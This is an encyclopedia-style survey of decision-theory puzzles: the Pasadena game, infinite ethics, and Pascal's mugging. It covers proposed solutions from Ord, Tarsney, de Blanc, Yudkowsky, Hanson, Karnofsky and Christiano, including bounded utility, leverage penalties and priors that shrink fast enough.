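Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the tosses as the right order for the sum. In their story, somebody writes each possible outcome and its payoff on a card, drops the cards and stacks them in a new order. The game hasn't changed, but adding up the cards from the top may now give a different total. The game doesn't need a coin either. Someone could throw a dart at a line and let the first half of the line stand for heads on toss 1, the next quarter for heads on toss 2, and so on. The probabilities and payoffs are the same, but there is only one throw, so the events have no order in time. The order of the tosses also doesn't always produce a total. If the player alternately gained and lost 2ⁿ, the running total would go 1, 0, 1, 0 forever.

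*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that order matters in decision theory, and that the real problem with the game is that the standard theory gives it several conflicting values. A contribution to *on infinite ethics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes to make a similar argument that an infinite sum has a meaning only as the limit of a finite process, so whoever uses the sum has to specify the process. This is sound advice for a mathematician who can choose the process, but the player has been told the probability and payoff of every outcome, and these don't favour one process over another.

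An argument from the Pasadena game's expected value proves too much, because the sum depends on the order of its terms. One person can choose an order that supports paying 100 units to play, and another can choose one that supports demanding 100 units before playing.

Expected utility theory also fails to rank the Pasadena game below the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays one unit more on every outcome. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, cite a result by Terrence Fine that the usual axioms allow a person to prefer the Pasadena game.

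### From the game to every other choice

Nobody is likely to meet a Pasadena game, but a small credence in meeting one is enough to cause trouble. Hájek and Smithson illustrate this with a choice between pizza and Chinese food. Suppose pizza is worth 10 and Chinese food is worth 6, and that each dinner carries a probability p of leading to a Pasadena game. The expected utility of pizza is then

$$10(1-p)+p-\frac p2+\frac p3-\frac p4+\cdots$$

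Multiplying the Pasadena terms by p makes them smaller, but the gains still add up to infinity, and so do the losses. By Riemann's theorem, the terms can have any total, depending on the order in which they are added, even if p is one in a trillion. The expected utility of Chinese food is undefined for the same reason, so the standard rule doesn't favour either dinner.

Giving some credence to the St Petersburg game is less disruptive, because both dinners then tie at ∞. But a person who gives some credence to a St Petersburg game with prizes, and some to one with equally large penalties, gets ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Ruling out the Pasadena game alone would therefore not solve the problem.

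Mark Colyvan suggested accepting that the Pasadena game has no expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rule of maximising expected utility would then apply to almost no decisions, because nearly every act has some chance of leading to a game like this. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover suggest that further axioms about preferences might give the game a definite value.

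### Worlds with infinitely many people

The same sums can arise without uncertainty. Peterson (2013) shows in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* that reordering can give an act any total value, even if the agent can predict all its effects. For example, imagine an infinite population, numbered arbitrarily, in which person 1 has a welfare of 1, person 2 has −1/2, person 3 has 1/3, and so on. The total is ln 2 if we count people in that order and half of ln 2 if we repeatedly count one happy person and then two unhappy ones, although nobody's welfare changes.

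Nick Bostrom has argued that infinite worlds threaten any ethical theory that ranks acts by the total value of the resulting world.

1. Some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. If so, the universe probably contains infinite amounts of both happiness and misery.
2. A person can change only a finite amount of either.
3. Adding a finite amount to infinity, or taking it away, leaves infinity. If happiness and misery are both infinite, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined whatever the person does.
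4. So no act makes the total better or worse, and saving a thousand lives is no better than doing nothing.

Philosophers call this conclusion infinitarian paralysis. Believing the universe is probably finite doesn't avoid it, because any positive credence in an infinite universe makes the expected total infinite or undefined.

A natural reply is that saving a life makes the world better because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This reply relies on the Pareto principle. But people who add up welfare usually also accept that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, or when, so two worlds are equally good if their welfare levels are the same except for their order. These two principles never conflict in finite worlds, but they can in infinite ones, as this example shows.

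| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

World B is the same as World A except that person 0 is better off, so Pareto ranks B above A. But we can also get B from A by moving every welfare level one place to the left. This only changes who has which level, so by the other principle the two worlds are equally good. So we can't accept both principles in full. Ord credits Luc Lauwers with a general proof.

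A compromise is to ignore the order only when finitely many people or times change places. The overtaking criterion does this for worlds that unfold over time. It ranks one world above another if its running total of welfare stays ahead from some time onwards. This respects Pareto, but it can't rank two worlds whose running totals keep overtaking each other. Ord reports that every ranking that satisfies both Pareto and this weaker principle about order either leaves some pairs unranked or relies on the axiom of choice. This principle of set theory guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them, so no one could write down a ranking that relies on it.

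Economists often give future welfare less weight the later it comes, which makes the total finite if there is a limit on welfare at each time. Discounting also affects ordinary decisions, because at a rate of 1 per cent a year, happiness 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of the same happiness today. Ord thinks it is a mistake to change how we value finite outcomes just to avoid problems with infinite ones.

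There may be a simpler answer for most acts. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that on many ways of extending ethics to infinite worlds, a person who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. This deals with step 3 of the argument above, because the change an act makes matters, not the total value of the world. They accept that it doesn't cover improbable but possible physical scenarios in which acts have infinite predictable effects. We can't ignore those scenarios, since even a small credence in them may leave an act without a defined expected value.

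### Comparing acts by their differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory applies a similar idea to gambles. Instead of working out the expected utility of each act separately, it takes the difference between their payoffs in each possible state of the world, multiplies it by the probability of that state and adds up the results. The relative expected utility of act A over act B is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(u_i(A)-u_i(B)\bigr)$$

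and a person should choose A over B if this is positive. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state, so it comes out ahead by exactly 1. The theory also works if the better game is slightly worse in one state. Suppose a game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game on every toss except the hundredth, where it pays one unit less. The total difference is 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹, so this game is still better.

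The method also solves the dinner problem if the chance of a Pasadena game is the same for both dinners and the same states lead to it. The Pasadena payoffs then cancel, and pizza is better by about 4. But as with Pascal's rival gods, the two chances must match exactly. If ordering pizza makes the game even slightly more likely, some states contain the game for one dinner and not for the other. Those states bring back the alternating series, which has no definite total.

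The theory also gives no price for the Pasadena game. Comparing the game with not playing means subtracting zero from every payoff, which leaves the original series. Peterson found another gap using two games that offer a St Petersburg ticket as a bonus. One game gives the ticket if the first heads comes on toss 2, and the other if it comes on toss 3. The first outcome is twice as likely, so the first game is better, but the difference between the games is ∞ − ∞.

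### Long runs of play

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Kenny Easwaran distinguishes two senses in which the average payoff over many plays can converge, and uses the weaker one to value the Pasadena game. If a player decides in advance to play N times, and N is large enough, the average payoff per game will almost certainly be very close to ln 2. Easwaran calls this value the weak expectation and takes it to be the fair price of a single game. The weak expectation of the Altadena game is 1 + ln 2, so the better game again gets the higher value.

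However, the average doesn't stay near ln 2 if play goes on forever. With probability 1, it eventually rises above any given number and also eventually falls below it. A player who can choose when to stop is therefore almost certain to make a profit at any fixed price per game. The value ln 2 depends on fixing the number of games beforehand.

It's not obvious that any of this should matter to someone who will play only once. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Sprenger and Heesen object even to the reasoning about long runs. A player guided by the near-certainty of an average close to ln 2 has to neglect the small chance that the average is far from it. But if it is acceptable to neglect very improbable results, the player could neglect only the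 worst ones, which leaves limited losses, unlimited gains and an expected value of ∞. Neglecting only the best results gives −∞. Insisting that good and bad results be neglected evenly is as arbitrary as insisting on the order of the tosses.

Sprenger and Heesen propose to solve the paradox by assuming that utility is bounded. They prove that as the number of Pasadena games grows, people with different bounded utility scales will all come to value the average payoff at close to ln 2 dollars. These people may still disagree about the value of a single game. The bound removes the paradox without any appeal to long runs.

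Easwaran's method also fails for some close relatives of the Pasadena game. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, outcome n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and the player gains n + 1 if n is odd and loses n + 1 if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the same series as before, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, but the game has no weak expectation. A single game has a 1/N chance of a gain or loss larger than N. In N games, the chance of at least one is therefore about 63 per cent when N is large, and one is enough to move the average by more than 1. Playing more games doesn't settle the average, because the payoffs that disturb it grow as fast as the number of games. The method also can't be applied to Peterson's infinite population, because that case has no game to repeat.

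### Ranking by chances instead of sums

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney tries to compare options by stochastic dominance instead of expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The Altadena game stochastically dominates the Pasadena game. Since the test doesn't involve adding up payoffs, their order can't affect the result.

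By itself, the test ranks too few options. For example, neither a 50% chance of 3 units nor 1 unit for certain dominates the other, because the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 3 and the sure thing gives a better chance of reaching 1. Tarsney's main idea is that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose a person cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what it will be, whatever they choose. Pick any level of total value, and suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the rest of the world falls short of it by less than 1 unit, the same chance that it falls short by 1 to 2 units, and the same chance again for 2 to 3 units.

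- Adding 1 unit for certain raises the chance of reaching the level by 1/1,000.
- An even chance of adding 3 units raises it by half of 3/1,000, or 1.5/1,000.

If something similar is true at every level, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing, in line with its higher expected value (1.5 against 1). But a higher expected value doesn't guarantee dominance when it comes from a tiny chance of an enormous prize. A one-in-10³⁰ chance of a prize can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than one in 10³⁰, however large the prize is, so a person may turn it down in favour of 1 unit for certain. Tarsney concludes that people are often permitted to refuse the St Petersburg game, although his theory doesn't forbid them to play it.

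This result is attractive because it explains why expected value works in ordinary cases without making it the basic rule. But Tarsney represents the value of the rest of the world as a real number. If the universe contains infinitely many people, that value may be infinite or undefined, and we can't add 1 or 3 units to it in the way the argument requires. So his theory would first need a way around Bostrom's problem, perhaps by counting only a finite part of the world.

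### Ord's infinite totals

Ord takes the opposite approach and tries to give infinite sums more precise values. He uses hyperreal numbers, each of which is represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. To evaluate an infinite sum, he writes down its running totals and treats the whole sequence as one hyperreal number. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and he calls the number this sequence represents ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, which represent 2ω.

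For worlds that unfold over time, this answers Bostrom's argument, because a finite improvement always makes a finite difference to the total. A world with one unit of welfare in every period is worth ω. If the first period instead has no welfare and the rest stay the same, the world is worth ω − 1, which is less.

The price is that order matters more than it did before. In standard arithmetic, the expected value of the St Petersburg game is infinite in whatever order we add the terms. Ord points out that his method gives it different values in different orders. If we go through the game toss by toss, each toss contributes 1, so the game is worth ω. If we go through the possible prizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, only the powers of two contribute anything, and the running totals are

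$$0,\;1,\;1,\;2,\;2,\;2,\;2,\;3,\;\ldots$$

The total after prize n is ⌊log₂ n⌋ (log₂ n rounded down), so the game is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinitely smaller than ω. At the millionth place, the sequence for tosses has reached 1,000,000, while the sequence for prizes has reached only 19.

Ord adopts the order of prizes, which has an awkward consequence if every prize rises by one unit, from 2, 4, 8 and so on to 3, 5, 9 and so on. At the fourth place, the original game has counted its prizes of 2 and 4, which total 2 when weighted by their probabilities. The improved game has counted only its prize of 3, for a weighted total of 1.5. The improved game moves ahead at the fifth place, with 2.75 against 2, but falls behind again at 8, 16 and every later power of two. Whether it has the higher value therefore depends on which places in the sequence count.

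The hyperreal numbers settle such questions with an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of places count as "large". Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a large set of places. Different ultrafilters can give different answers, as in Ord's example of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and so on. The total is positive and infinite if the odd-numbered places form a large set, and negative and infinite if the even-numbered places do. Nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, so Ord treats a claim as definitely true only when it holds under every ultrafilter, which leaves this sum without a definite sign. He also suggests that adding up payoffs by probability, from the worst outcomes to the best, might avoid some of these problems.

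We can apply Ord's method to the Pasadena game too. If we count all gains and losses up to size ω, the total is infinitely close to ln 2. If we count gains up to ω and losses up to ω², we include about two losses for every gain, and the total is infinitely close to half of ln 2. Both methods include every finite payoff. Using the same limit for both gains and losses is tidier, but it is still a choice.

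Ord acknowledges other limits of his theory, including that he has no principled reason for stopping at ω rather than at another infinite number. Stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite term, but it would halve the toss-by-toss value of the St Petersburg game. His theory also gives a St Petersburg ticket an infinite value, although the ticket is certain to pay a finite prize. A person could therefore trade something worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋ for the ticket and be sure to regret it. Ord thinks we may have to accept this.

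The theory's answers about infinite worlds also depend on when and where people live. Suppose the successive periods of a world contain 1, 2, 3, … units of welfare. If everything happened one period later, the periods would contain 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and the world would be worth ω less, even though no life had changed. Ord replies that this is unavoidable for anyone who accepts Pareto, since the delayed world also has one unit less than the original in every period. For a world spread through space, he adds up the welfare inside an expanding sphere. The sphere needs a centre, and nothing in physics determines where it should be.

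His theory also remains fanatical about infinite value. Any ordinary positive chance of an outcome worth ω, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, is worth more than any finite good, and more than the St Petersburg game if that game is valued at ⌊log₂ ω⌋. Ord doubts that better arithmetic can fix this, because very large finite prizes cause much the same problem. His best guess is that morality sometimes permits people to choose the option with less value.

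## Pascal's mugging: finite threats that outgrow their improbability

Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager in which every reward and threat is finite. It relies on unbounded utility rather than infinite value, so critics can't dismiss it by objecting to the arithmetic of infinity.

### The two muggers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, introduced the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the simulated world of a 1999 film, and the arrows are a notation for enormous numbers.) Yudkowsky grants that this is extremely unlikely, since our world would have to be a simulation and the stranger would have to be in touch with somebody outside it who owns a vast computer. But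 he thinks the number of victims is far larger than the odds against the threat being real, so paying has the higher expected utility.

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI. A person would dismiss the mugger's threat, but a machine that maximised expected utility using something like the universal prior would act on the result of the calculation. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back something better tomorrow. This Pascal maximises expected utility and thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to provide any finite amount of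 happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep whatever promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name his offer, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is

$$10^{-16}\times 10^{18}-1=99$$

happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger could have asked for much more than a wallet. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a survey of proposed solutions, points out that he could have asked Pascal to join a cult or help bomb some buildings.

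### What changes when the stakes are finite

When the stakes are finite, half the chance of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth half as much, so tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is no longer as good as paying. Hájek's objection to the wager therefore doesn't apply. Bostrom's Pascal says he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

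When the stakes are finite, a low enough credence can justify refusing. In Bostrom's story, Pascal should keep his wallet if he gives the promise a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Yudkowsky says in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that he would happily give a random stranger's claim to such powers a lower probability than that, and that the payoff in Bostrom's story is therefore too small to show the problem. The argument needs payoffs that grow faster than any reasonable credence shrinks.

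### Short names for enormous numbers

In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, one arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation.

- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 takes this one step further. A short program can calculate any of these numbers, given enough time and memory, and adding an arrow makes the program only a few bits longer. Under the universal prior, each extra bit merely halves a hypothesis's weight.

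Yudkowsky later used smaller numbers to make the comparison easier. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 10 raised to the power of a googol. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googol lives. A sceptic can reply that a full description of the stranger, his powers and his motives would take more than 332 bits. Its weight would then be less than 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one. If the stranger promises a googolplex lives, the sceptic would need the description to be more than three googol bits long, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the description takes a million bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and multiplying a googolplex by this removes only 301,030 of its googol zeros.

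Yudkowsky considered giving less weight to hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. This penalty would rule out vast simulated crowds, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the problem extends far beyond muggers. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considers an agent in an unknown environment. The environment is a function that takes a whole number, representing an act, and returns a whole number, representing its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k.

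The theorem has three assumptions.

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. This means that a program can take any hypothesis's number on a standard list and return a positive fraction no larger than the hypothesis's probability. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable, so the universal prior qualifies.
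- The utility of the outputs is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of choosing k is

$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

where f ranges over the hypotheses, p(f) is the probability of f, and U(f(k)) is the utility of the result that f predicts. De Blanc proves that this sum doesn't converge.

1. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which record how much a program of a given size can produce before it stops.
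2. For any computable function g, B(n) is greater than g(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose this were false. Adding a large enough constant to g would then give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By a result called the recursion theorem, there is a program that knows its own place m on the list and outputs F(m). But this program is among the first m programs, so B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
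3. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis gives the known results for the inputs the agent has tried. For any other input, it gives a result whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output for k.
4. Look at the probability floors of the hypotheses made from the first n programs, and let q(n) be 1 divided by the lowest of them, rounded up. Because q is computable, B(n) is greater than q(n) for infinitely many n.
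5. For each such n, take the program that produced B(n). Its hypothesis has a utility of size at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so its term in the sum has a size of at least 1.

The terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero. Here, infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1, so the sum can't converge. Unlike the Pasadena series, this sum has no finite total in any order.

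If utility always stays between −M and M for some number M, the sum converges to a value in that range because the probabilities add up to 1. So, under these assumptions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent chooses a policy, which specifies what it does after every possible history, and its utility depends on its whole sequence of observations. If utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is ∞ or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If it has neither limit, the expected utility is undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the hypotheses that cause the problem fit everything the agent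 has observed so far and differ only about the future.

De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, although it has drawbacks. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Or its utility could depend on something besides its observations, as it does for people who care about their families and not just about how their families appear to them. The theorem wouldn't apply to such an agent, but its expected utilities might still fail to converge. De Blanc's last option is an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. This example shows that the theorem depends on assuming computability, but it is of little use to someone who values happy lives, since a program can count those.

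### No mugger needed

The hypotheses in de Blanc's proof don't have to involve a threat or a promise. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives a simple example for someone who values total happiness and counts every copy of a happy life separately. Imagine that the universe is a program that produces everything this person has observed so far and then runs a happy life m↑↑↑m times. If the fixed part of the program takes C bits, the whole program takes about C + log₂ m bits. Its contribution to the expected utility of any act is roughly

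$$\frac{2^{-C}}{m}\times(m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m)$$

The constant C is huge because the program includes a record of the person's whole past, but C stays the same as m grows. Doubling m halves the program's weight but multiplies the number of lives by a vastly larger factor, so the sum diverges.

The person in this example has the same problem whether they pay a mugger, refuse to pay or never meet one. Yudkowsky regrets that his original post didn't make this clear. A good reply to the mugging should therefore also explain how expected utilities can converge.

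### Does the chance fall as the promise grows?

Bostrom's Pascal makes a tactical mistake by stating the same probability for every promise the mugger might make. Baumann argues in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Pascal reasons this way himself early in the dialogue, when he doubts that the mugger has as much as 20,000 livres.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, objects that the comparison with money is misleading. A mugger may run out of money, but magic that could supply a thousand happy days could equally well supply a quadrillion. The chance of delivery then depends mainly on whether he has the magic. Baumann could answer that the magic might have limits, which does make larger promises less credible. But if we give any credence to the magic having no limits, the probability of delivery stays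 above a fixed minimum, however large the promise.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that there can't be such a floor on the probability that the mugger keeps a promise, because there are infinitely many possible promises and their probabilities would add up to infinity. This would follow if he could keep at most one of them. But one kind of magic could enable him to keep any of them, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. For example, a reliable friend may be 90 per cent likely to keep each of a thousand promises, and those probabilities add up to 900.

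Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let Pascal state the probabilities as a formula. He gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of

$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(x+1{,}000)}$$

No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. But the mugger brings in his Boss, who says that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising Pascal the same x days. If x is 100 and the Boss's story is true, the promises together are worth about 10²³ days. Pascal gives the story only a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being true, but the promises are still worth about 115,000 days to him.

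Pascal could switch to a formula in which the probability falls exponentially with x. But as the mugger points out, Pascal's only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet. If he refuses to give any formula, he needs to explain why he assigns probabilities to other strange events. Hiller and Hasan think these answers are ad hoc and offer a different reply.

### Muggers who cancel out

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Hiller and Hasan develop this into a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection. One of the mugger's companions might reward Pascal for refusing. More generally, they argue, every far-fetched benefit of paying is matched by a benefit of not paying that is just as likely and just as large, but the mugger draws attention to only one side.

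They also deny that the mugger's claim to have special powers makes it more likely that he has them. Someone who could give away quadrillions of happy days would hardly need Pascal's wallet, but an ordinary swindler would, so the demand for it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers.

This reply doesn't let Pascal ignore every small risk. Suppose the mugger might knock him out at any moment. Pascal could divide this danger into quadrillions of tiny possibilities, one for each instant. He should still step back, because doing so makes all of them less likely and creates no matching danger.

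Yudkowsky had already objected that the two sides won't balance exactly. Suppose the chance that paying saves a googolplex lives is about 10⁻⁵⁰, and the chance that it kills as many differs from this by one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying that difference, 10⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, by a googolplex still gives an enormous number. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. But lacking a reason to favor either side doesn't make them exactly equal, just as it didn't with rival gods. And if Pascal's probabilities and utilities meet the conditions of De Blanc's theorem, neither side has a defined total, so the totals can't be equal.

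The argument about the mugger's motives can also prove too much. Suppose it persuades Pascal that refusing is very slightly more likely to bring the great reward. Refusing is then worth astronomically more than paying, and he should give up his life savings, if necessary, to avoid handing over ten livres.

### A penalty on influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reply in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If the mugger is telling the truth, his victim has power over an enormous number of people. Such positions must be rare, because most people in a vast population can't each have sole control over most of the others. Hanson therefore proposed making a hypothesis less probable in proportion to the number of people it places under one person's influence. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

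He supports the penalty with a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for the fate of X people, and that at most ten such decisions can affect any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/X chance of having this much influence over X people. If we ignore the factor of 100, a 1/X chance of saving X lives is worth one life, however large X is. Unlike Pascal's exponential formula, this penalty has a rationale that doesn't depend on the mugging case.

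With the influence penalty alone, the mugger's offer is still worth about one life, which would be a bargain at five dollars, so Yudkowsky adds the usual penalty for complexity. A story that takes K bits to describe and promises X lives then gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ/X, so its expected value is about 2⁻ᴷ lives. Summed over all such stories, these values have a finite total, whereas the influence penalty alone gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges as in the St Petersburg game.

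The title of *Pascal's Muggle* refers to the objection that no experience could convince someone who started with a small enough credence in the mugger's claim. (Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.) Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and shows Pascal the computer that contains a googolplex people. If Pascal started with a credence of one in a googolplex, he would need more than three googol bits of evidence to reach even odds, but taking in a million bits a second for a century would give him only about 3 × 10¹⁵. He would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted all the data if it implied that humanity could one day have a googolplex descendants.

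Yudkowsky found a partial answer. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the victim's credence from 1/X to a billion divided by X. Multiplying this by X lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so the victim pays. The value of paying then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. But the victim still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, and Yudkowsky finds it strange to pay while believing that.

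*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes us too pessimistic about ordinary large problems. Climate policy may affect trillions of future people, so we would have to start with odds of about a trillion to one against being able to influence it. The objection isn't very serious, because about 40 bits of evidence would overcome those odds. Yudkowsky calculates that even influence over 10⁸⁰ future lives requires only about 226 bits.

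The same survey raises a harder problem about infinite populations. If people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 could decide the fates of people 1 to 1,000, person 2 the fates of people 1,001 to 2,000, and so on forever. Everyone would then control 1,000 fates, although nobody's fate would depend on more than one person. This is impossible in a finite population, and Yudkowsky limits his argument to the finite case.

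The counting argument also has trouble with beings who matter but make no choices. In a universe with one decision-maker and a googolplex of contented animals, that decision-maker has vast influence, so counting decision-makers gives no penalty. Yudkowsky suggests counting everything that can have effects, whether or not it makes decisions. This restores the penalty only if the decision-maker reasons as if they could have been one of the animals.

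### A vast universe without a fulcrum

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the discussion of his post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). The influence penalty makes it improbable that one person's choice decides the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, but it doesn't make it improbable that 3↑↑↑3 people exist, since they might all lead ordinary lives without unusual influence. A short program could describe such a universe, so the universal prior gives it substantial weight. For somebody with unbounded utility, the expected value of the universe as a whole still diverges.

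Christiano supposes that the distant people's decisions are correlated with mine. If 3↑↑↑3 people reason as I do, and I treat my choice as settling theirs too, then even my choice of sandwich has enormous stakes. But how to count other people's correlated choices is disputed, and someone who counts only the effects of their own act can reply that the distant people are the same whichever sandwich I choose.

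Christiano prefers to give up unbounded utility. He thinks that if utilities are very large but bounded, the best way to pursue an enormous good is usually to "maximize option value, figure out what's going on, stay sane", and paying the mugger is unlikely to achieve it.

### Wild estimates

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that an estimate of an act's value is only evidence about that value. We should combine it with our prior, and the rougher the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior. When he reposted the essay on Less Wrong, he offered this as a possible solution to Pascal's mugging.

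A standard statistical model shows how it works. Suppose our prior for the value of an act is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates the value at X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. The adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. But the error in a wild guess may be as large as the guess itself. In that case, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim makes the act look less valuable.

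Karnofsky's adjustment is good advice about charities, because the results of earlier programmes give us a reasonable prior and a reason to distrust estimates far outside it. It is less clear that it solves the mugging, because it relies mainly on a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very improbable. A value 100 standard deviations above the mean is about 10²¹⁷¹ times less probable than one at the mean, whereas the influence penalty for affecting 100 people is only a factor of 100. Karnofsky says his general point doesn't require a normal distribution, and he is right, because many other priors also pull rough estimates down. But de Blanc's sum still diverges when we combine an estimate with a universal prior. The adjustment therefore stops the mugger only if we already have a reason to adopt a prior that makes vast outcomes improbable enough.

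### Priors that shrink fast enough

Such a prior is mathematically possible, as the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post. Unbounded utility causes no trouble if very good and very bad outcomes are sufficiently unlikely, and they remain so after ordinary learning. Suppose the expected size of a person's utility is 10, and the person learns something that had a probability of one in a thousand. The expected size afterwards is at most 10,000, which is still finite.

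The drawback is that the person has to give up the computable floor in de Blanc's theorem. They must give some short, coherent hypotheses far less credence than their simplicity suggests, only because so much would be at stake if those hypotheses were true. Two people who agreed about all the evidence but valued different things might then have to disagree about the facts. For instance, someone who cares about animals would have to give less credence to a universe full of them than someone who doesn't. To justify his combined penalty, Yudkowsky suggested that every possible universe might have a fixed share of reality, which its inhabitants divide between them, but he said he was confused about this.

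*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* favours a probability that falls in proportion to the reward, because a faster fall makes the decision depend on whether the mugger offers the reward in one promise or splits it into several. Suppose the chance of receiving a reward worth R is 1/R². A single promise of 10,000 is then worth 0.0001, but a hundred separate promises of 100 are worth 1 in total, so a mugger who failed with the large promise could succeed with the small ones. A proportional fall avoids this, but it gives the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … again unless something else, such as a complexity penalty, makes the terms smaller. The faster fall may also be less strange than it looks, since a hundred modest promises can be more believable than one extravagant promise.

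Christiano also doubts that a prior can settle a question about preferences. Even if a person is sure never to meet a lottery with a divergent expected value, we can still ask which of two such lotteries they would prefer, and the prior doesn't help them answer.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It treats refusing to pay as obviously rational and such confidence as the most promising justification for refusing. But it concedes that evidence might overturn even an extreme prior.

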